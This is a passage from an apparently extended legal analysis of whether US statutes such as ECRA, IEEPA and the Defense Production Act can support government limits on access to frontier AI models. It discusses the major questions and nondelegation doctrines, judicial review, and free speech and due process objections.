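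GOLD EAGLE has better protection, but only for part of what it might do. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, and a senior official acknowledged that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. But the Act expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Two developers could therefore share a newly found software flaw through the clearinghouse, but the Act would not protect them if they also agreed on who may use their next models. These protections expire on December 11, 2026, under the same stopgap law as the DPA's main powers, unless Congress extends them.

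A developer that could prove that the government compelled it to take part might have a better defense, because the government, not the companies, would have made the decision. Any public assurance that the companies took part voluntarily would weaken that defense. The present Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what the White House asked, but private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. They generally have four years to sue, so a suit over the June 2026 list could begin under the next President.

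## Would the major questions or nondelegation doctrine defeat such restrictions?

If officials order a developer to turn away American customers, they will have to defend the order under an older statute, probably by reading it broadly. The people who lose access could raise two objections, both based on the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts reject an executive claim to power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over legislative power without an intelligible principle to guide its use. A court that accepts the major questions objection holds only that the statute does not cover the order, while a court that accepts the nondelegation objection strikes down part of the statute.

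### From tobacco to student loans

The major questions doctrine grew out of cases in which an agency used a plausible reading of an old law to claim enormous power. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Food and Drug Administration sought to regulate cigarettes under a law that defined drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body." That definition fits nicotine fairly well, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency lacked the power to regulate cigarettes. The FDA had long denied having that power, and the justices doubted that Congress would have decided the future of such a large industry so indirectly.

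*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine." Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency interpreted this to include shifting electricity generation nationwide from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held 6–3 that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for this and lacked it. The plan had never taken effect, so the Court was judging only the power the agency claimed.

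*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. The Biden administration cited it as authority to cancel about $430 billion of student debt after the COVID-19 pandemic. The government argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly because nobody can foresee the emergency. The Court rejected that argument, again by six to three.

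The justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about how it works. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, so the executive loses without specific language even if its reading is otherwise reasonable. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as a way of reading words in context. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel, few parents would think they had approved the trip, even though it is fun. But Barrett would accept less obvious clues than explicit permission, such as evidence that earlier babysitters had made the same trip with the parents' approval.

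### The tariff case

The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, less than four months before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government argued that IEEPA's power to "regulate ... importation" includes the power to tax imports.

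The Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government had found no statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA's long list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and no earlier President had used the Act to impose one. The government's reading would also have let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

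The majority agreed on how to read the text but, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) puts it, "fractured sharply" over the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the government lacks clear authorization |
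| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Congress gave clear authorization, and the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs |

Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 possible actions in IEEPA's main grant of power, from nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so she thought a tariff would be "the odd man out." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on the committee reports, which describe a power to freeze or control foreign property.

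In the main dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that President Nixon had defended a 10 percent tariff in 1971 under identical words in IEEPA's predecessor, and that an appeals court had upheld it. Congress copied those words into IEEPA in 1977. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a President could block all imports from China but could not impose even a one-dollar tariff on them. Roberts answered that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers because they are taxes.

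That answer makes the case less useful to someone who loses access to a model. IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and a ban on access is a prohibition. The government could therefore lose on tariffs and still win on a ban, at least where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property.

### The argument against limits on domestic access

Opponents of a domestic limit could put their argument in three premises:

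1. The government is claiming a power of vast economic or political significance.
2. The major questions doctrine binds the President, and it applies in matters of national security.
3. The statute behind the limit is old or unclear about that power.

If these are true, the limit fails unless the government can show clear authorization.

A licensing system for all frontier models would almost certainly be significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. It would decide which companies could sell, and perhaps which could buy, a technology that firms in many industries want. The Supreme Court has found the doctrine relevant to an eviction ban with an estimated economic impact of nearly $50 billion and to a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers.

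The June order is a closer case because the government could argue that an 18-day order about one company's foreign users is very small compared with student debt relief or tariffs.

Courts usually look at how much power the government's reading of a statute would give it. When the Supreme Court blocked the eviction ban in 2021, it asked whether the same reading would let health officials order free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working at home. Commerce would face a similar question. If a server's reply to a foreign user is an export, Commerce could require licenses to serve foreign customers of almost any online software. If the risk of resale justifies cutting off Americans too, it could also control domestic sales. The government would have a stronger case if it proposed a limit, such as restricting only models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, and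 explained where the statute draws that line.

### The President and national security

Some judges have doubted that the major questions doctrine restrains the President, who, unlike an agency, answers to voters. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took that view in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), a case about a vaccine rule for federal contractors, but later vacated the ruling as moot. The position has been harder to defend since the tariff case, because three justices applied the doctrine to the President's own orders. The dissenters did not argue that Presidents are exempt in domestic matters. The issue would hardly arise under ECRA, since the Commerce Department issues orders under that law.

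National security is the government's better defense. Kavanaugh argued in *Learning Resources* that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. The doctrine is meant partly to keep Congress from giving away its power by accident, a concern Kavanaugh considers weaker in foreign affairs, where Congress has delegated broadly since the founding. The doctrine also rests on an assumption about what Congress probably meant, and in foreign affairs Congress usually wants the President to have room to act.

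Kavanaugh relied partly on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention. The Court read those words to allow detention in the United States of an American citizen whom the military accused of fighting with the Taliban. Kavanaugh also cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, although no statute specifically authorized this.

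Gorsuch replied that the President had some constitutional power of his own in both cases, as commander in chief in *Hamdi* and as a negotiator with foreign governments in *Dames & Moore*. He would relax the doctrine where the President has such power, but not whenever an order serves a foreign policy goal. Otherwise, he warned, a few loose words in a statute could give the President Congress's powers to borrow and spend. He asked whether the climate and pandemic cases were also foreign affairs cases, since both problems are global. Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's test unworkable because courts have never settled which powers belong to the President alone.

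Roberts was more cautious. He wrote that a foreign affairs exception makes little sense for tariffs, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone, but he left open whether one might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." The government would surely rely on that distinction to defend export controls.

Neither view helps the government much with the Ohio citizen in Case A. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs applied to foreign goods, not goods made in America. A model that an American company runs in Virginia for an American customer is entirely domestic. The government could answer that the restriction is meant to keep the model from Russian intelligence, and Kavanaugh did accept that foreign policy measures can have large domestic effects. But a foreign policy measure with domestic effects is different from a rule about domestic sales. Under Gorsuch's test, the President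 might have independent power to stop an attack in progress, but it is hard to see what constitutional power would cover choosing the first customers for a new product.

Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs and called the issue open. The other six would not necessarily side with the government, since Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found the tariffs unlawful without using the doctrine.

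### The doctrine applied to ECRA

Judges who apply the major questions doctrine commonly look for four signs that a statute does not clearly grant the claimed power: the executive has suddenly found the power in an old law, it previously read the law differently, the subject lies outside the agency's usual work, and the statutory language is obscure.

Commerce's past reading of its rules is the most awkward of these for the government. BIS used to advise that hosted software was generally not an export, much as the FDA long denied that it could regulate tobacco. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented application of export control law to the mere use of a model.

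The government has good answers to these objections when the restrictions apply to foreign users. Congress passed ECRA fairly recently, in 2018, and the law expressly covers releases of technology to foreign persons inside the United States. BIS routinely judges where sensitive technology might end up. Congress wrote section 4817 for emerging technologies, so it must have expected Commerce to control things that did not exist in 2018.

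That last argument explains why ECRA can cover a new item, such as a set of weights, but not why using an item should count as receiving it, which is the new step in the government's theory. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing for the order "novel and uncertain." The doctrine somewhat strengthens the already reasonable objections of the engineer in Case B and the Canadian developers in Case C, but the foreign affairs exception would be strongest in those cases.

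For Ohio, the doctrine is mostly a backup argument. Kavanaugh, who strongly supports it, noted in *Learning Resources* that courts don't need it when the government's reading fails under ordinary interpretation, as it probably does for the domestic sales in Cases A and D. If a judge found "includes" in the definition of export ambiguous, the doctrine would be a strong reason not to read the definition as covering domestic sales.

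### The doctrine applied to IEEPA

Using IEEPA to restrict domestic sales would invite a major questions objection, because the government would have to base a very large power on the words "any interest."

The tariff case strengthens this objection independently of the major questions doctrine. In a passage that six justices joined, Roberts described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." The Ohio buyer is not a foreign actor or a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce. The opinion declined to define the outer limits of the President's power over imports, so the phrase is not a holding about domestic sales, but it clearly indicates how the majority understands the Act. Jackson would also give real weight to the committee reports, including the House report's statement that IEEPA should not reach purely domestic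 transactions.

An order aimed at foreign customers is much safer from a major questions challenge. Presidents have used IEEPA to block foreign transactions for almost half a century, so the power is neither new nor obscure. IEEPA's exceptions for information would probably be a bigger obstacle for the government than the major questions doctrine.

### The doctrine applied to the DPA

The doctrine matters most under the DPA, because the Act's text gives the government a serious argument for controlling sales between Americans.

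The government could also cite *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a wartime case about a fuel oil dealer in Washington, D.C. Officials found that the dealer was ignoring the rationing rules and barred it from receiving oil for resale for most of a year. The dealer argued that a power to allocate did not include a power to punish. The Supreme Court upheld the order because taking scarce oil away from a dealer who misdirects it is a way of distributing oil efficiently. The allocation law in that case was worded much like the DPA, so the government could argue that Congress knew when it passed the DPA in 1950 that allocation might mean refusing supply to a particular American business.

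The best answer comes from the same decision, in which the Court said it would have viewed the case differently if officials had cut the dealer off for reasons unrelated to distributing fuel. An order that withholds a model for fear of misuse, when spare computing capacity is available, looks like that situation.

Critics of President Biden's 2023 AI order argued that the Defense Production Act covers production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considered this a weak objection to the order's reporting rules, probably rightly, since those rules don't restrict what companies can make or sell. The objection is much stronger against an order that forbids sales. The institute calls one possible form of licensing under the Act, in which officials would allocate chips only to companies that met license conditions, an "unprecedentedly aggressive use" of Title I.

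A broadly worded statute can still authorize a large measure if officials have long used it for similar ones. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court allowed a vaccine mandate for millions of health workers at facilities that take federal money. The statute mentioned health and safety but not vaccines, and the Department of Health and Human Services had always set health and safety conditions for these facilities. Reserving server time for power companies during a wave of attacks would fit this pattern because it resembles the allocations of the 1950s, but barring access for everyone outside a list would not.

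Individual justices' votes are harder to predict on the DPA than on the other two laws. Kagan and Sotomayor reject the major questions doctrine and have read broad emergency statutes generously, as Gorsuch pointed out in the tariff case, so they might find the DPA's wide wording sufficient. But Kagan objected that the tariffs would make the limits in other trade laws pointless. An unlimited allocation power would likewise make the findings that Congress requires before the President controls the civilian market pointless.

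### One letter or a licensing system

The economic stakes are smaller when Commerce restricts one company, and BIS has long sent letters to single firms. A judge who thinks Commerce went too far could rule that the letter exceeded section 744.22 or ECRA without discussing major questions. That seems the most likely outcome in a case like Anthropic's.

A series of letters would be different. If Commerce sent the same letter to every leading developer and lifted each one only after the company agreed to terms, it would have created a licensing system without writing a rule. At the July hearing on export controls, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies, according to S&P Global. A challenger could use a pattern of letters to show that Commerce was claiming much more authority than any one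 letter suggested.

The government would have little chance of defending an openly industry-wide system under present law. Such a system would require the government to license domestic sales, set safety standards and choose among customers, and no single statute clearly authorizes all three. In *West Virginia*, the Court also gave weight to Congress's repeated refusal to adopt a similar program, but Congress has not repeatedly refused to adopt AI licensing.

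### What counts as an intelligible principle

The nondelegation objection, by contrast, assumes that the statute does cover the order. The Supreme Court's test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which upheld a law letting the President adjust tariffs to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. Congress may give such choices to the executive if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for making them.

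The Court has struck down federal statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, according to the Harvard Law Review's case note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which calls the doctrine's test "remarkably lax." Both cases date from 1935 and involved the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court rejected a section that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped beyond state limits, because Congress had not told him when or why to do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court threw out the convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers who had broken a "code of fair competition." Trade groups could write these codes for whole industries, and the codes became law once the President approved them. Congress had given almost no guidance about their content.

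But a year later, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Court upheld a delegation in foreign affairs. Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Court wrote that foreign affairs often require a discretion "which would not be admissible were domestic affairs alone involved."

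Governments have long cited *Curtiss-Wright* for broad presidential power, but Gorsuch argued in *Learning Resources* that the decision itself was modest. The law covered one class of goods and two countries, and the President had to consult other American governments first. The opinion's sentence about domestic affairs also makes the case a poor precedent for controlling what people inside the United States may buy.

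In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined, 6–3, to tighten the nondelegation test. Phone companies pay into a fund that supports service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries, and Congress had set no rate or cap. The Court held that the duty to raise a "sufficient" amount for the listed purposes gave the FCC enough guidance. Kagan's opinion also confirmed that Congress must give more guidance when the power it delegates affects the whole economy.

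Commentators disagree about how much of the nondelegation doctrine remains. *Surprise! USF Decision Signals Admin Law Revolution* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Kavanaugh's separate opinion in the case probably ended efforts to strengthen the doctrine. A Cato Institute article argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a law on nondelegation grounds in future. Both can be right, because the doctrine may survive in principle and still almost never decide a case.

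### Would the three statutes pass?

Lower courts have repeatedly upheld IEEPA against nondelegation challenges, usually in criminal cases. In *United States v. Arch Trading Co.* (1993), the Fourth Circuit upheld the Act in a prosecution over a contract with Iraq. The Second Circuit did the same in *United States v. Dhafir* (2006), which involved a doctor who sent money to Iraq in violation of sanctions. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had dealt with Iranian companies and marketed software to them. The courts found that the Act limits the President enough because it requires him to declare an emergency over an unusual foreign threat and report to Congress, and because it excludes some transactions from his control.

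These cases all involved dealings with a foreign country under sanctions. They do not establish that IEEPA would be constitutional if it reached purely domestic sales, because nobody had read the statute that way.

ECRA would probably be just as safe from a nondelegation challenge. The Ninth Circuit upheld its predecessor, the Export Administration Act, in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), and ECRA states its policies in more detail than many laws that courts have upheld. The DPA's standard, "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," is vaguer. But the Supreme Court has accepted standards as loose as the "public interest" for broadcasting licenses, and the DPA requires the President to make specific findings before controlling general distribution.

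In a *Learning Resources* dissent that no other justice joined, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the nondelegation rule covers only the power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. He thinks foreign trade is a privilege, so Congress may freely delegate control of it. But he would not let Congress delegate rulemaking over interstate trade, even in clear words. On this theory an export license would be allowed, while a DPA order that sets rules for American buyers and sellers might be unconstitutional. Gorsuch thought the distinction had no basis in the Constitution's text.

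### Unpublished criteria

Under the nondelegation doctrine, a court would examine the statute Congress wrote, not how well officials explain their choices. The administration has published no test for choosing trusted partners, but that does not show that Congress gave it unlimited discretion.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by limiting itself. It rejected an appeals court's suggestion that the EPA could save a vague law by adopting stricter criteria of its own. By the same reasoning, a valid statute does not become invalid because officials keep their criteria secret.

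A list that rests only on EO 14409 raises even less of a delegation problem, because the order contains no delegation from Congress. The simpler and stronger objection to such a list is that officials have no authority at all.

Secrecy does create fairness problems. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused aid to a Native American couple who lived off the reservation, under a rule that appeared only in an internal manual. The Court held that the agency could not use an unpublished rule to deny benefits to people who otherwise qualified. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), a federal appeals court held that Atlanta had to use ascertainable standards when deciding who got a liquor license.

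The excluded firm in Case D could argue that it deserves at least as much. The government would answer that nobody has a right to early access and that publishing a detailed test could reveal secrets about cyber defense. The secrecy concern is a reason to withhold some details, but it does not explain why a company cannot find out whether it may apply.

### Do developers hold government power?

Because developers help choose the trusted partners, the restrictions may also conflict with a separate rule against giving government power to private parties, who may use it against their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." Scholars usually count the case separately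 from the two 1935 nondelegation decisions.

A private body may still help if officials make the decision. In the phone subsidy case, a private company estimated how much money the program needed, and the challengers argued that the company was in effect setting the charge. According to SCOTUSblog, Kagan rejected this because the FCC reviewed the estimates, set the rate and "is in control." The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* adds that she also rejected the "combination" theory, which the appeals court had accepted, that two delegation claims too weak to succeed separately could succeed together.

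Under this test, a list that a developer proposes and officials approve looks acceptable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list for Mythos 5 at any time, which shows that the government was in control. The rule does not apply if a developer picks its own customers without any official order, because it is then exercising no government power.

A nondelegation problem would arise if officials generally banned sales of a model and let a private company decide who was exempt. Suppose Commerce required a license for a model but automatically granted one to any firm the developer named. An excluded security firm could argue that the developer was deciding who is exempt from a federal rule. Its case would be stronger if the firms already on the list could vote on new members, because its main rival could help decide whether it got the product. The government could fairly easily avoid this problem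 by having an official make and record each decision.

### Which objection is stronger?

The major questions objection is the stronger one for now. Challengers have won several important cases with it since 2021, while the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on nondelegation grounds in more than 90 years. Accepting the major questions objection would also threaten fewer other laws. Kavanaugh warned that the nondelegation argument in the tariff case would have endangered asset freezes, embargoes and many other national security laws. A judge who held only that the DPA does not authorize customer lists would leave those laws intact.

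A Yale Journal on Regulation essay suggests that the major questions and nondelegation doctrines are connected. The Court may have left the nondelegation test alone because it had already dealt with excessive delegation through the major questions doctrine and by ending deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If the DPA let the President deny any service to any American for any defense-related reason, it would begin to resemble the law the Court struck down in 1935. A court could avoid deciding whether that is constitutional by reading the Act as granting power only over shortages. For challengers, the nondelegation doctrine is most useful as a reason to prefer this narrower reading.

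Under ECRA and IEEPA, the ordinary text already favors the Ohio buyer, so it is a better argument for her than either doctrine. Under the DPA, she may well need the major questions doctrine, and it would give her a good chance of defeating an order based only on fear of misuse. The engineer in Case B and the firm in Case C should expect less help from that doctrine because both deal with foreign persons.

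If Congress passes one of the pending bills, its clear language will mostly remove the major questions objection to blocking a dangerous model. Clear language does not defeat the nondelegation objection, but that objection would probably fail because "serious and immediate danger" gives officials more guidance than "public interest" does. A law that also let officials choose a model's first customers, with no standard for choosing, would be much more vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge.

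## Can a court review the restriction?

How closely a court will review a restriction depends heavily on which power officials used. Courts review Treasury's sanctions and orders under the DPA in the ordinary way, but they examine export control decisions much less closely because Congress exempted them from the general law on court review. Commerce used export controls for its June order against Anthropic's models, so that order was the hardest kind to challenge. A plaintiff also needs standing, which an excluded customer may lack.

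### What ordinary review offers

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a person harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set it aside. The action must be final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences.

An agency action can be final without being formal. In the supply-chain dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Hegseth's social media post barring defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic was final. Hegseth ran the department, the post took effect at once, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly withholding further work from companies that ignored it. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant the post literally because he had no power to issue such an order. Judge Lin rejected this because it would put the most plainly unauthorized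 orders beyond review.

Once an action is final, the court can decide whether a statute authorized it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret the statute themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. They also check whether the agency followed the required procedures, which for a general rule usually include publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Finally, they check whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious," which it is if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on a factor Congress did not want it to consider, or gave a reason that its own evidence contradicts.

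An agency can also lose because its stated reason is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court kept a citizenship question off the census because the official reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. Officials may favor an outcome from the start, as long as they then genuinely consider the matter. Under this rule, a judge could have compared Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence with Sacks's remarks about getting Anthropic to fix a safety flaw. A court that rules for the challenger normally vacates the order, which ends it for everyone.

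### How the answer changes with the statute

ECRA blocks nearly all court review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts "the functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. "Functions" is broad enough to cover a rule, a license denial or an is-informed letter. In a student comment on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties, Moloney (2025) complains that listing decisions often lack transparency and get little judicial review, and proposes that officials give listed companies a fact-based justification.

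IEEPA has no such exemption, so courts review what Treasury does under it. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit reviewed a penalty against Epsilon Electronics, a California company that had sold car stereos to a distributor in Dubai. Treasury concluded that the company should have known the goods were going on to Iran. The court accepted that conclusion for most of the shipments but sent the last five back to Treasury because it had not properly addressed contrary evidence. An AI developer accused of ignoring diversion would want a court to check Treasury's handling of the evidence in the same way.

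*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) is even closer to the AI dispute. Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding cryptocurrency transfers that North Korean hackers had used, and six of its users sued. The Fifth Circuit accepted that the hackers were a real danger but ruled against Treasury because the programs at the center of the service, which nobody could change or control, were not "property" under IEEPA. Challengers in the AI dispute would have less success arguing that the government skipped notice and comment, because the APA exempts foreign affairs functions from that requirement.

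The government would have difficulty arguing that a DPA order is immune from court review under the APA. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts "any regulation" under the DPA from sections 551 through 559 of the APA, which cover rulemaking and hearings, but not from sections 701 through 706, which cover court review. Until 1992, the DPA excluded all "functions exercised" under it from nearly the whole APA, in wording much like ECRA's today. Congress then replaced that text with the narrower exemption.

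The same section requires an agency to give the public at least 30 days to comment on a DPA regulation and to answer the comments in writing. The agency can issue a temporary regulation before taking comments if it finds, and explains in print, that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the wait impracticable. An allocation scheme for the whole AI industry would have to follow this procedure. An order to a single developer is arguably not a regulation. If so, the comment rule would not apply, but a court could still review the order.

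The government might argue that a DPA order counts as the President's act, because Congress gave the power to the President, who delegated it to Commerce. Trial judges have disagreed about a similar argument over permits for cross-border oil pipelines. The argument looks weak, because IEEPA also gives its powers to the President, and courts routinely review Treasury's use of them.

In a current case, a court has reviewed a DPA order. On March 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable Offshore to restart California oil pipelines that had been shut since a 2015 spill. The state sued under the APA, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg 2026) reports that on August 19 Judge Stephen Wilson refused to block the order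 because he read the DPA as letting the President override state law. California lost because of how he interpreted the Act, not because the court declined to hear the challenge, and it appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

A month earlier, Judge Dolly Gee had read the Act more narrowly in a related suit. She noted that Sable had shown no other contracts that would have to give way to the ones the order favored. In her view, the priority power does little more than decide which contract comes first. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, a priority order for a frontier model would be hard to defend unless other customers were competing for the same server time.

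### When the President decides

The APA applies to agencies, and the President is not one. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the state had lost a House seat after the census and challenged how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The Secretary of Commerce sent the totals to the President, who reported them to Congress. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not final, since the President could still change it. It also held that courts could not review the President's own act under the APA, because Congress had not expressly applied the law to the President.

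In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard argued that the President had violated the base-closing statute and therefore the Constitution. The Court ruled that exceeding statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional violation, and that courts cannot review a choice Congress has left to the President's discretion. It distinguished *Youngstown*, in which the government had admitted that no statute covered the steel seizure.

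This gives the White House a reason to cite a statute for an access list, even if the statute is a weak basis for it. If it cites nothing, an opponent can argue, as the steel companies did, that the President is making law alone. If it cites the DPA, which lets the President allocate as "he shall deem necessary or appropriate," much of the case becomes a dispute about discretion. But a separation-of-powers claim may fail too, since Lin rejected Anthropic's.

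Challengers usually avoid the President's immunity by suing the officials or agencies that carry out the order. The steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Sawyer, not Truman. Anthropic sued the agencies that Trump had told to stop using Claude, and it won against those that had acted but not against those that had done nothing or taken only interim measures. Someone challenging an access list therefore has to sue an agency that has gone beyond interim measures.

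Court review may be difficult if White House staff choose the trusted partners, because an adviser who only helps the President is not an agency. The NSA, whose director decides which models EO 14409 covers, is part of an agency. An office in the White House complex can also be an agency if it has its own authority. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit treated the Office of Science and Technology as an agency because it evaluated federal research programs as well as advising the President. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether an office with its own authority approves the list of partners.

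### What is left when the APA is closed

A court can sometimes stop an official who has plainly exceeded their statutory authority, even when the APA does not apply. Lawyers call this ultra vires review. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the federal labor board had put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers without first letting the professionals vote on it, as the statute required. The Supreme Court let their union's president sue although no statute provided for review at that stage.

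The leading decision under ECRA is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Commerce put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labor. The company pointed out that the ECRA provision on the list refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that ECRA withdraws APA review but does not rule out every lawsuit. He quoted an earlier decision that calls a claim of the kind still allowed "essentially a Hail Mary pass." The company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory." An ordinary mistake in reading the statute would not be enough.

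The court ruled against Changji. ECRA lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute if no law prohibits it, and its policy section lists the protection of human rights. The court also deferred more than usual to the government because the case concerned foreign policy. In the AI dispute, Commerce could cite this catch-all power if the two provisions in the June 12 letter failed. But the power exists only to carry out ECRA, so it does not turn something that is not an export into one.

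The Supreme Court took an equally narrow view in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a challenge to a federal license for storing nuclear waste in West Texas. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for six justices that a challenger cannot present an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. An ultra vires claim requires that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute.

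These decisions weaken the arguments against the June order. The objection that section 744.22 covers only "specific" exports has strong textual support, but that section is BIS's own regulation, and Katsas doubted that violating a regulation can support ultra vires review. The argument that hosted access is not a release would probably fail too, even if it is the better reading, because a court would treat the government's view as at most a routine error. *Loper Bright* may not help challengers, since it rests largely on a section of the APA from which ECRA is exempt.

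A challenger's best claim is that Commerce skipped the public identification process in section 4817, which is fairly close to a clear and mandatory command. But Commerce also based the letter on section 744.22, and a court might uphold the order if either basis is valid.

A developer could also disobey the letter and defend itself later. ECRA requires a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, and in a criminal trial prosecutors would have to prove that the transaction needed a license. Few executives would take that risk, because a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

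### Free speech and notice

ECRA's exemption does not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee raise such claims even though the APA did not let him challenge the dismissal itself.

A free speech claim needs something that counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think it protects text that people produce with a model, because the model is their tool, but gives the model itself no rights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections. In 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company rely on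 its users' right to receive speech. That right is probably the best starting point for the citizen in Ohio. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

If access is speech, a license requirement is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a quick decision and prompt court review, so ECRA's exemption from review would weaken the government's case. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had needed an export license to publish an encryption program, partly because the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case,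 so it is not binding, and the government then loosened the rules.

The government responds that it wants to limit what a model can do, not what anyone says. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok because Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos. A limit on autonomous hacking fits that reasoning well, but shutting people out of a whole model, including its help with contracts and homework, would burden far more speech than is needed to address hacking.

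A due process claim challenges the procedure the government used. Officials must normally give notice and a chance to respond before they take away property or liberty. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the order itself, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

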